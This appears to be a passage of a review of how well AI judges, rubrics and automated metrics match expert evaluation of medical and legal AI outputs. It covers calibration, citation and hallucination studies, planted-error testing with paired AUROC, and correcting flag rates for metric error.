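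Combining judges' scores removes mistakes only if the judges make different ones. In the study by Rouillard and colleagues, at least one of the three models made a severe-risk error on eight diagnoses, and at least two models did so on five of those eight. Averaging the three scores therefore produced no fewer severe errors than the best single model did. However, the averaged scores ranked individual diagnoses slightly more like the panels did than any single model's scores.

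### Why the conclusions differ

Rouillard and colleagues call a calibrated jury a "trustworthy and reliable proxy" for expert evaluation in medical benchmarks. Pakull and colleagues conclude that AI judges are "not a safe substitute for experts" in evaluating German clinical texts. Four differences between the studies help explain the disagreement.

The South African jury used three of the strongest commercial models of mid-2025, while the German judges were smaller or open-weight models that a hospital could run itself. Sensitivity varied hugely within the German audit, which shows how much the choice of model can matter. But neither team ran both kinds of model on the same texts, so it is unknown how much of the gap between the two studies comes from the models. Stronger models have since replaced all of them, and neither study's error rates apply to the newer models.

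Automated judges can perform worse in languages other than English, as a study in Rwanda found for Kinyarwanda. The flashcard results show that a judge can come close to physicians in German, at least on very short answers. Long clinical notes full of local abbreviations may be harder to judge.

The most important difference between these studies may be whether the judges had a reference answer. The South African jury had a specialist panel's diagnosis to compare with, and the flashcard judges also had a reference answer. The judges in the German audit had to decide for themselves whether a summary was accurate or a letter contained an error, which is harder than comparing an answer with a good one.

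In the South African study, the jury scored each diagnosis against a panel's diagnosis of the same patient. This suits a benchmark, because the panel diagnoses each patient once and the jury can then score any number of models against that diagnosis. Rouillard and colleagues used their jury in this way on about 3,000 further diagnoses. But a hospital checking an AI system's diagnosis of a new patient has no panel diagnosis to give the jury, so the study's result does not justify using a jury there.

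**Ranking systems or deciding single cases.** The South African team mainly wanted to know whether average scores and rankings were right, while the German team counted every decision that would have changed. By the German standard, the South African jury would have looked no better. Before calibration, its models gave a different score from the human panel 68% to 80% of the time. Second human panels differed from the first 63% to 70% of the time.

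The German figure of 57.2% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many categories would change if a single expert replaced the panel. Other results from the audit include a human benchmark. Every judge's average error was significantly larger than that benchmark on the report summaries, but on the nursing summaries most judges were about as close to the experts' median score as the benchmark was.

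Calibration could probably have corrected some of the German judges' mistakes. The judge overrated succinctness on nearly all of the report summaries, a consistent bias that a calibration curve can remove. Calibration would not have found the errors that the judges missed or stopped a judge from changing its verdict when two texts swapped places.

A preference for model-written text is harder to correct because it affects only some candidates, so a single curve for all texts would leave model-written ones with an advantage. Rouillard and colleagues found no sign that their jury's members favoured diagnoses from their own companies' models; the average difference was at most 0.04 points. However, they compared AI models with one another, not with the ward doctors, whose diagnoses made up only 30 of the 330 used for calibration. In the flashcard study, four of five models favoured their own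 answers, marking them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did.

The two teams agree more about practical use than their conclusions suggest. Pakull and colleagues accept that a judge with a known bias may still rank versions of a system consistently, and that judges can select texts for experts to read. Rouillard and colleagues used their jury in a similar way, having it score AI models' diagnoses as if the ward doctors' diagnosis were correct. A panel was more likely to disagree with the ward doctors when these safety scores were lower.

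### How thin most validation is

Most studies of AI judges in medicine check them less thoroughly than those described here. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 studies from 2023 to early 2026:

| Check | Studies, of 49 |
|---|---|
| No human experts at all | 13 |
| No test for any bias in the judge | 36 |
| Test for whether the order of answers matters | 3 |
| Test for whether a judge favours its own output | 2 |
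| Test for bias across race, gender or income | 1 |
| Test for whether scores stay stable over time | 0 |

The 36 studies that involved experts used a median of three experts each. With so few, one unusually strict or lenient clinician can change the result considerably. In 27 of the 49 studies, all the AI judges were OpenAI GPT models.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that a judge related to the system it evaluates may have the same gaps in its knowledge, and that ordinary agreement statistics cannot distinguish accurate evaluation from shared ignorance. That limitation applies when evaluators compare one model with another. Comparison with independent experts can reveal a shared gap if the experts have the missing knowledge, but more than a quarter of the studies included no experts.

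The literature is also growing too fast for any group to check. Of the 134 studies in the larger review, by Li, Li and colleagues, 7 are from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Ninety used OpenAI models as judges, most often GPT-4o, which first appeared in 2024. Only 8 studies took steps such as swapping the order of answers or testing whether a judge prefers longer ones. The largest group in the review was the 54 studies on clinical decisions, 5 of which dealt mainly with clinical safety and quality.

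## What validation studies in law have found

Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. A program can catch an invented case by looking it up, but catching most other errors in a legal answer takes some legal judgement. Studies that compare AI evaluators with legal experts on such errors have produced very mixed results.

### Four checks on one citation

Take an invented example. In 2026 a tenant asks an AI tool whether she can stop paying rent because her heating is broken. The tool replies:

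> Yes. You may withhold rent until your landlord makes the repair. *Marlow v. Denby* (2016): "A tenant need not pay for a home that is unfit to live in."

| Check | Result | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Yes | Look it up in a database of decisions |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Yes | Search the decision for the exact words |
| Does the case support the advice? | No | Find the relevant passages for a lawyer to read |
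| Is it still good law in this court, on this date? | No | List later decisions and new statutes for a lawyer to assess |

The quoted sentence appears in the decision, but only where the court summarises the tenant's argument. The court allowed that tenant to withhold rent only if she gave written notice and paid the money into a court account. The decision comes from a neighbouring state, so it does not bind the courts where the tenant receiving the advice lives. Her state passed a law in 2024 that lets tenants deduct the cost of repairs but not withhold rent. She could face eviction if she follows the advice, even though the citation passed both checks that a program can do reliably.

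### False citations in Japanese bar exam answers

Even the simpler checks can produce a misleading rate. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning*, had three models write 189 answers to essay questions from the Japanese bar exam. A law school graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent by hand. A mention counted as false if its name or number matched no real source, or if it misquoted the source.

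Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 381 were false (14.8%), compared with 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%). The combined rate of 22.4% describes neither kind of citation well. A model could lower it by citing more statutes, even if its precedents were just as unreliable. Only one person marked the citations, so it is unknown how often a second marker would have agreed.

Seven experts from a law faculty, one for each subject, also graded the answers. Without example answers or statutes in the prompt, the models ranked in exactly the opposite order on the two measures:

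| Model | Mentions of statutes and precedents | False | Experts' average score, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 681 | 34.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 144 | 14.6% | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 103 | 11.7% | 16.2 |

GPT-4o made the fewest false citations partly because it cited so little. The pattern did not hold when the researchers added example answers and the relevant statutes. Claude 3 Opus then had both the lowest false citation rate (5.1%) and the highest score (37.1). These models are now old, so the rates do not describe current models, but a false citation rate cannot be used to measure the quality of legal answers.

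### Commercial research tools in 2024

Legal research tools search a database of real legal documents before they answer, which should prevent most invented cases. In spring 2024, a Stanford team put 202 questions to three such tools and GPT-4, and published the results in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025.

Legal experts on the team coded every answer by hand. They called an answer a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim or did not apply. They counted refusals and correct answers without the necessary citations as incomplete. Their definition of hallucination is much broader than a check for invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which the researchers considered true only in the sense that the links led to real documents, a standard a tool could meet by citing the same famous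 case in every answer.

To test the coding, a fourth person recoded 48 answers using only the written instructions. The codes matched 85.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Because the sample was small, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reproduces the study's main hallucination rates, including 43% for GPT-4. The results for the three legal tools were:

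| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

When incomplete answers are left out, roughly half of Ask Practical Law AI's answers contained hallucinations, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. The two tools seem about equally safe if judged only by their hallucination rates across all answers, including incomplete ones.

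Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described one California decision as good law and cited the later case that had overturned it as support. Westlaw's tool credited a court with a policy that the defendant had announced. Checking only that the cited cases exist would have missed both errors.

The rates may not apply to current products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to describe older versions of the tools. The questions also included traps, such as false premises and overturned cases, so the rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use.

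### Hallucination as a failure of legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* that evaluators should judge each important legal claim together with the authority behind it. A claim has warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the situation, is current and has the legal weight the system gives it. Legal weight matters because a dissenting opinion or an agency's web page can be real and relevant without being legally binding.

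They would also assess how a system responds when it lacks authority for an answer. It might narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, give a warning or decline to answer. A system that refused everything would score badly, because it would withhold information it could have given safely.

The main example is a person who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A system that answers yes can cite a real federal rule about appeal deadlines, but another part of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the citation is real and relevant but does not support the answer.

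The example shows why citation checks are insufficient, but it does not show that evaluators need a new concept, because an ordinary answer key listing "60 days" would have caught the error. The harm also depends on when the person asks. Someone who asks on day 10 would appeal early, while someone who asks on day 40 might give up an appeal that is still possible.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their labels on 18 answers containing 42 pairs of claims and authorities. They wrote the answers themselves and deliberately gave every answer that relied on a general rule a real and relevant source. The pilot therefore shows that the labels can separate the two kinds of failure, but it doesn't measure how often real systems fail in this way. Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge this limitation and say their case would be weaker if warrant scores rarely changed the outcome of an evaluation.

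Another objection is that expert labelling takes too much time. Its proponents estimate that labelling answers to 250 questions would take 125 to 250 expert hours. An AI judge could propose labels, but they want experts to confirm those for high-risk claims such as deadlines. Other critics say law is too contested for reliable labels. Proponents reply that annotators can mark a question as unsettled and penalise a system that presents one side as settled law.

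The best argument for checking warrant is that a system can reach the right answer from the wrong law, which an answer key cannot detect. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in Chinese law. It tested 18 AI agent setups on 3,414 tasks and used an AI judge to examine the agents' reasoning as well as their answers. When agents answered objective questions correctly, the judge found at least one legal error in their reasoning 68% of the time on average.

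This result depends heavily on the AI judge. Three legally qualified experts checked 1,395 of its decisions and agreed with 86.9% of them, while they agreed with one another on 95.07%. That is a larger and more favourable validation than most in law, but small error rates can add up because the judge checks each piece of reasoning for as many as 19 kinds of legal error. If each of 19 checks had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the judge would report at least one error in 62% of flawless pieces of reasoning. Right answers with wrong reasons may well be common, but the 68% could be a large overestimate.

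### Where AI judges failed

In Poland, candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, have to write a judgment as part of their exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the exam under the same time limits as human candidates. The official committee marked their judgments, and so did GPT-4o, using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis:

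| Judgment written by | Committee, of 100 | GPT-4o, of 100 | Committee on legal provisions, of 30 | GPT-4o on legal provisions, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three judgments that the committee failed. It also barely distinguished the worst from the others. Its language marks for the two stronger models were close to the committee's, which suggests it gave too much credit for legal-sounding prose. One judgment cited articles of law that do not exist, yet GPT-4o gave it 28 of 30 points for its use of legal provisions. A simple database lookup could have caught the false citations.

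Three judgments and one older AI judge, GPT-4o, are too few to estimate an error rate. The result is still a useful counterexample to the pattern in medicine, where AI judges did better with a reference answer. GPT-4o had a reference answer here and still missed errors that the committee considered disqualifying.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and used two techniques to extract the passages its predictions were based on. For ten cases, a legal expert also selected passages. A second expert then judged all 30 sets of passages, three per case, on whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one.

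Three AI judges answered the same questions. Their kappas with the second expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, and the plausible range for the highest was 0.05 to 0.71. These results give little reason to trust the AI judges, but they are too imprecise to show how poor the judges are. Because the study used only one expert as the reference, it also cannot show whether another lawyer would have agreed with that expert more closely.

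All three AI judges were older open-weight models, which may explain part of the result. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared ten models with Korean lawyers on 44 problems. Strong models from Google and OpenAI agreed well with the lawyers, while weaker open models agreed much less.

### Larger and more favourable studies

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026) surveyed 19 evaluations of automated graders for legal writing and found that a rubric written for the specific task improved agreement with people more than anything else. The table combines some of the results it collected with those of two other studies. *GradeLegal* (2026) tested 27 models on German exams, and *LegalScope* (2026) compared automated scores with lawyers' scores on questions from real cases.

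| Texts | Sample | AI judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to US legal research questions | 341 pass-or-fail criteria | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 | Kappa 0.64 |
| US law school exams | 205 student scripts | Correlation 0.78 to 0.93 | Only one question regraded |
| German public law exam | 16 student scripts | Weighted kappa up to 0.91 | Weighted kappa 0.91 |
| German criminal law exam | 71 student scripts | Weighted kappa up to 0.60 | Not reported |
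| Model answers on real cases | 280 answers | Correlation 0.31 | Weighted kappa 0.56 to 0.68 |

The first result is the most relevant to checking legal AI because practising attorneys judged answers that models had written. The AI judges appear to do better than the attorneys partly because the study compared the AI judges with a majority of three attorneys, not with individuals. The 0.91 for German public law is less impressive than it looks because it is the best of many results on just 16 scripts, and some of those results would be high by luck.

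Student exams may also be easier for an AI judge to grade than AI-written text. A student who misunderstands the law often writes a confused answer, so the judge can do well by rewarding clear prose. But models write fluently even when they are wrong, as the Polish committee found.

*LegalScope* supports this concern. Its automated scores followed human scores closely on exam questions but not on real cases, where the correlation for individual answers was 0.31. Many poor answers cited plausible rules but applied them too broadly, missed a condition or added facts that were not in the case record. For instance, some invented details of an appraisal but still received most of the points for citation and argument.

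Averaging scores over many answers improved the AI judge's agreement with humans. Across 28 models, the correlation between automated and human scores was 0.70, compared with 0.84 between two lawyers. The AI judge was less reliable at ranking the models, with a rank correlation of 0.46 compared with the lawyers' 0.71. A developer could use the AI judge for a rough comparison of systems, but a second lawyer would give a better one.

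### Gaps in legal validation

Some validation studies in law could not have revealed a dangerous AI judge. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested its AI judge on three scripts from the Brazilian bar exam, all by candidates who had passed, so the test could not show whether the AI judge would identify a failing answer. In *BriefMe* (2025), a study of legal briefs, one of the researchers reviewed the ratings of both the experts and the AI judge and considered the AI judge's more reliable. A review by independent lawyers who did not know the source of each rating would have provided stronger evidence.

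Legal questions can also have several defensible answers. German examiners are not allowed to mark a well-argued, defensible solution as wrong just because it differs from theirs. Nagl found no study that had tested whether automated graders follow this rule. He describes a study of Thai bar exam answers in which three examiners disagreed because the grading rules did not cover the point. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that matched the majority's reading or came close to it, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. An AI judge with a single reference answer could therefore flag sound legal advice as an error.

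Most legal tests also use questions that lawyers have already clarified and organised. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that people without a lawyer often leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. Three models did worse when the researchers altered exam questions to resemble such requests. The tenant with the broken heating, for example, might not mention which state she lives in. A metric that lawyers have validated only on complete questions may not detect that the system should have asked her.

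## Testing whether the metric notices serious errors

A metric can agree with experts on nearly every ordinary output and still miss the most dangerous errors. A random sample may contain too few of these errors to reveal the problem. If one discharge note in 500 contained a tenfold overdose, doctors who rated 1,000 random notes would see only about two.

Agreement with experts also doesn't show what a metric responds to. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, compared metrics with clinicians' ratings of AI-written hospital summaries. Metrics with no exposure to clinical text correlated well with the ratings, but they relied too heavily on how much of a summary was copied from the patient's record. Such a metric could give a good score to a summary that copies an outdated dose.

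Error injection helps with both problems. Evaluators plant a known error in an output and check whether the metric's score changes. They can plant as many rare errors as they need, and because the rest of the output stays the same, a consistent drop in the score must come from the error.

### Planting an error

The procedure has five steps:

1. Evaluators choose the error types with clinicians, ideally starting from mistakes in the system's real outputs.
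2. They take an output and plant one error in it. For example, "warfarin 5 mg daily" becomes "warfarin 50 mg daily".
3. They check that the edited output contains only that error and still reads naturally, and clinicians confirm that the error is serious.
4. The metric scores the two versions separately.
5. Evaluators compare the scores for each type of error.

Evaluators should also make some harmless edits, such as swapping the order of two drugs in a list. If the score falls as often after these as after edits that introduce serious errors, the metric is reacting to the editing itself.

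Checking the edit is difficult, especially for omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that 32% of the facts in their clinical notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Wrong doses pose a similar problem. If a note gives the dose twice and the evaluator changes only one of them, a metric may detect the contradiction without recognising the overdose.

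### Paired AUROC

A pair of outputs is a win if the original scores higher than the version with the error, a loss if it scores lower, and a tie if the scores are equal. Paired AUROC is the share of wins plus half the share of ties. With 30% wins, 60% ties and 10% losses, it is:

0.30 + (0.60 ÷ 2) = 0.60

A value of 1 means that the original always scores higher. A metric that guessed, or that never reacted to the errors at all, would get 0.5. (AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a related statistic for unpaired data.)

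Very different metrics can have the same paired AUROC:

| Wins | Ties | Losses | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 |

The second metric gives both versions the same score for four errors in five, but it never gives the worse version a better score. The third metric's score always changes, often in the wrong direction. Evaluators should therefore publish the shares of errors for which the score moves in the right direction, moves in the wrong direction, and stays the same.

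A high paired AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a metric can detect dangerous notes in daily use, when a hospital has only one version of each note. If an overdose lowers a note's score from 92 to 90, the metric ranks that pair correctly, but many safe notes may score 85. A metric used to flag individual notes still needs to be tested for sensitivity and false alarms at a fixed threshold.

### Planted errors in three medical benchmarks

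In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used error injection to test the rubrics in HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a similar benchmark built from real medical cases posted online.

The researchers took 13 types of error from the literature on medical AI and revised them with a clinical panel. The types include wrong doses, wrong thresholds (such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80), invented studies, omissions, and advice that is too urgent or not urgent enough. The paper calls all of them hallucinations, using the term more broadly than most definitions do.

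OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two other models decided which types of error would fit each answer, and a further model planted one error without reference to the rubric. A program then checked that the edit was small enough, and an AI judge checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. This produced 6,344 pairs.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs, hardly more than the 68% expected by chance when four in five answers are "yes", so the overall figure is weak evidence about any particular error. But the reviewers agreed on every wrong dose, wrong threshold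 and case of under-triage (advice to wait when the patient needs care).

The rubrics often failed to register the errors:

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tied | Version with error scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. HealthBench Professional had the most, probably in part because its rubrics are so short.

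Results varied widely by type of error. These are some of the results for HealthBench:

| Planted error | Reviews that called it serious | Original scored higher | Paired AUROC | Answers with no specific criterion for the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 72.8% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Omission | 94% | 33.6% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 0.541 | 72% |
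| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Invented study | 50% | 18.8% | 0.516 | 95% |

Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least often, although every reviewer considered them serious. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should recommend urgent care, but can't list every number a system might get wrong.

Farrow and colleagues conclude that this lack of coverage is the main problem. It cannot be the only one, because even the criteria that did concern the planted error had an average paired AUROC of just 0.61. Longer rubrics produced fewer ties but did not improve the paired AUROC, because the wrong version too often scored higher on the extra criteria. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the usual grader, GPT-4.1 (0.656 compared with 0.608), but more than half of Gemini's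 results were still ties.

### Remedies and their false alarms

The Oxford team tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each of the 13 error types, such as one that deducts points if the answer cites an invented study. The new criteria caught 90.6% of invented studies and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but only 30.8% of wrong doses, 16.7% of wrong thresholds and 2.2% of omissions.

The grader rarely penalised the original answers under most of these criteria. The exception was failing to ask for more information, for which it penalised about 45% of the answers.

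The 90.6% for invented studies was also misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader flagged 29 of the 30 as fabricated. It also flagged 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. The grader apparently flagged almost any added study as fake. The low false alarm rate on the original answers did not reveal this, presumably because few of those answers cited studies in the same way.

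In the second remedy, GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched the web for each one and decided whether the results supported it. The researchers ran this check on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. It isolated the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged that claim as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors.

However, it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original responses. Some of these flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified that o3's answers were free of errors. The result shows that a search can find errors that a rubric misses, but it gives no reliable false alarm rate until someone checks those answers. A hospital that used the check as a filter would have to review more than half of its unedited answers.

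### Missing facts and skipped steps

AI judges have difficulty detecting omissions even when they have the full source. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes from consultation transcripts and tested eight AI judge designs. On a paired measure where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Without the complete note for comparison, no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than complete ones.

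A judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote didn't solve this. Having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. A version with separate steps caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single-prompt version caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial note-writing products, reports that the single prompt caught 58.9% of omissions graded critical. Both versions missed omissions when the fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

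On this evidence, an AI judge would probably not notice that the clotting test is missing from the invented discharge note. Doctors may do better. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual mistakes.

The information available to a judge also matters. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, studied AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. She planted one fault in each of 416 runs, such as an order for the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test, and had six AI judges assess the faulty and correct runs separately.

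When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs, and they flagged faulty runs with the same final answer no more often. An evaluator who tested only faulty runs could have concluded that the judges caught about half the faults, when they were detecting none of them. When the judges saw the full log of actions and responses from the record system, they flagged 6% of correct runs and flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often.

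MedGemma, a model with medical training, still missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught them all. The judges were worst at catching cases where an agent misreported a value from the record. Of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, nine had explanations that noted the reported value contradicted the record. In at least some of these misses, then, the judge recognized the error but didn't treat it as dangerous, which clearer instructions might correct.

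### Other designs

Evaluators can also plant errors of different severity. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* for MedVAL, a Stanford University method for training models to check medical text. They told a model to write summaries, translations and answers with errors at one of four risk levels, from none to high.

The model did not always follow these instructions, and it made mistakes of its own. Twelve physicians therefore graded the 840 test outputs by their content, without knowing which errors the researchers had requested. Their labels are more trustworthy than labels based on the instructions alone, and the test includes some natural errors. But the outputs have no otherwise identical originals for comparison, so the test cannot isolate what a metric responds to.

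Before MedVAL training, GPT-4o flagged 83.5% of the outputs that physicians considered unsafe and passed 86.1% of the safe ones. After training, it graded the four risk levels better overall and passed 90.6% of the safe outputs, but it flagged only 79.2% of the unsafe ones. On 90 outputs that several physicians had rated, GPT-4o was non-inferior to a single physician, with a margin of 0.05 on the F1 score.

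Another design changes the source instead of the output. In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) started with transcripts of medical consultations and their summaries. They had a model remove selected facts from a transcript, and medical scribes checked and corrected the result. If the patient no longer mentions knee pain but the summary still lists it, the summary contains a hallucination. In the resulting Leave-N-Out dataset, N is the number of facts removed, so a good metric should report more hallucinations as N rises.

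The advantage of this design is that nobody has to write a convincing false sentence. The Amazon team also collected model-written summaries with natural errors and asked clinical experts to mark the errors, which allowed a direct comparison with the planted ones.

### What planted errors cannot show

The comparison produced different rankings. The table shows how strongly three methods' results correlated with the number of errors:

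| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE, an existing metric that checks claims | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| A model compares lists of facts from the transcript and summary | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| A single prompt lists unsupported facts | 0.13 | 0.23 |

A developer who relied on planted errors would have chosen FENICE, which was the worst of the three metrics on natural errors. Success on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a metric will work in practice. Failure is more informative, because a metric that gives the same score to 5 mg and 50 mg of warfarin has a serious weakness, however it performs elsewhere.

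Thresholds set on planted errors may not carry over to real outputs either. When Fox and colleagues applied their judges to real notes from commercial products, none of those thresholds worked, and they had to set new ones. Detection also depends on which system wrote the outputs. In the Oxford study, the rubrics detected planted errors more easily in answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a weaker model, than in answers from o3 (0.664 against 0.608), partly because OpenBioLLM-70B's answers were shorter. A test on an old system's outputs could therefore overstate how well the metric will work on that system's successor.

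Planted errors also can't show how often a system makes each kind of mistake, and they don't cover mistakes nobody thought of. Experts still need to read a random sample of real outputs, and the next test can include planted examples of any new kinds of error they find.

### Shared blind spots

The model that plants the errors may also limit the test. If it has not learned that levofloxacin can strengthen the effect of warfarin, it will not plant an error involving that interaction. A judge with the same gap would then never be tested on that error, and in daily use it would approve notes that contain it.

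Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

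Suppose a system gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a judge without an answer key would also get 120 of those 200 wrong. If the judge gives the same wrong answer as the system on 60% of those 120, it will mark 72 of the system's errors as correct. If their wrong answers were random, they would match on a third of the 120, and the judge would mark only 40 errors as correct.

Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge cannot recognise a correct answer to a question it would get wrong itself. An old judge may therefore be unreliable for deciding whether a new system is better.

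Agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness for the same reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors and agreed with each other more than with human labels. MedVAL's training data has a related weakness, because GPT-4o both planted the errors and rated their severity. The researchers kept only examples where the two results matched closely, which would have removed most errors that GPT-4o could not recognise.

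Adding judges can even make a metric miss more errors. In Ghafouri's study, individual judges caught 49% of misreported values on average, but a majority vote of all six caught only 35%. When most judges miss an error, they outvote the ones that catch it.

Giving the judge the relevant facts makes it less dependent on its own knowledge. In another experiment by Farrow and colleagues, three graders compared correct and false answers to 490 medical questions. With a general rubric, which included criteria such as whether the answer was accurate, their paired AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.79. With rubrics that listed specific facts from the source, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.83, so the weakest grader improved most. These rubrics were written with unusually direct access to the right answers, which a hospital would often lack.

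A check that works differently from the judges can also catch faults they miss. Ghafouri wrote a program that applied fixed rules to the full patient record. It caught every skipped laboratory test and 70% of misreported values, but none of the wrong medical codes, which the judges nearly always caught. A majority of the judges detected 87% of all planted faults, and adding the program raised this to 97%. The program flagged only 9 of the 587 unedited runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted, and in all 9 the agent had not looked up a laboratory result it needed.

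## Correcting a measured rate for the metric's mistakes

As in the first section's example, false alarms can push a metric's flag rate well above the true harm rate. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 10,000 discharge notes are harmful (2%), and the metric that checks them has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 180 of the harmful notes and 490 of the 9,800 safe ones. The flag rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only about 27% of the flags are right. Evaluators who know the metric's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flag rate to the harm rate.

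### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Every flag is either a harmful note that the metric caught or a false alarm, so:

flag rate = harm rate × sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the harm rate gives:

flag rate = harm rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the harm rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening tests:

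harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital, the corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%.

The result depends heavily on getting the specificity right. Here is the corrected rate for the same flag rate of 6.7% under different assumptions:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected harm rate |
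|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 95% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 94% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 93% | below zero |
| 80% | 95% | 2.3% |

A one-point error in specificity changes the corrected rate far more than a ten-point error in sensitivity, because almost all the notes are safe and specificity determines how many safe notes the metric wrongly flags. A negative corrected rate means that the assumed specificity implies more false alarms than the total number of flags observed. Evaluators usually replace a negative rate with zero, but this is not evidence that the system is harmless.

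The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect metric and 0 for one that flags harmful and safe notes equally often. The closer it is to zero, the more the formula magnifies any error in the numerator.

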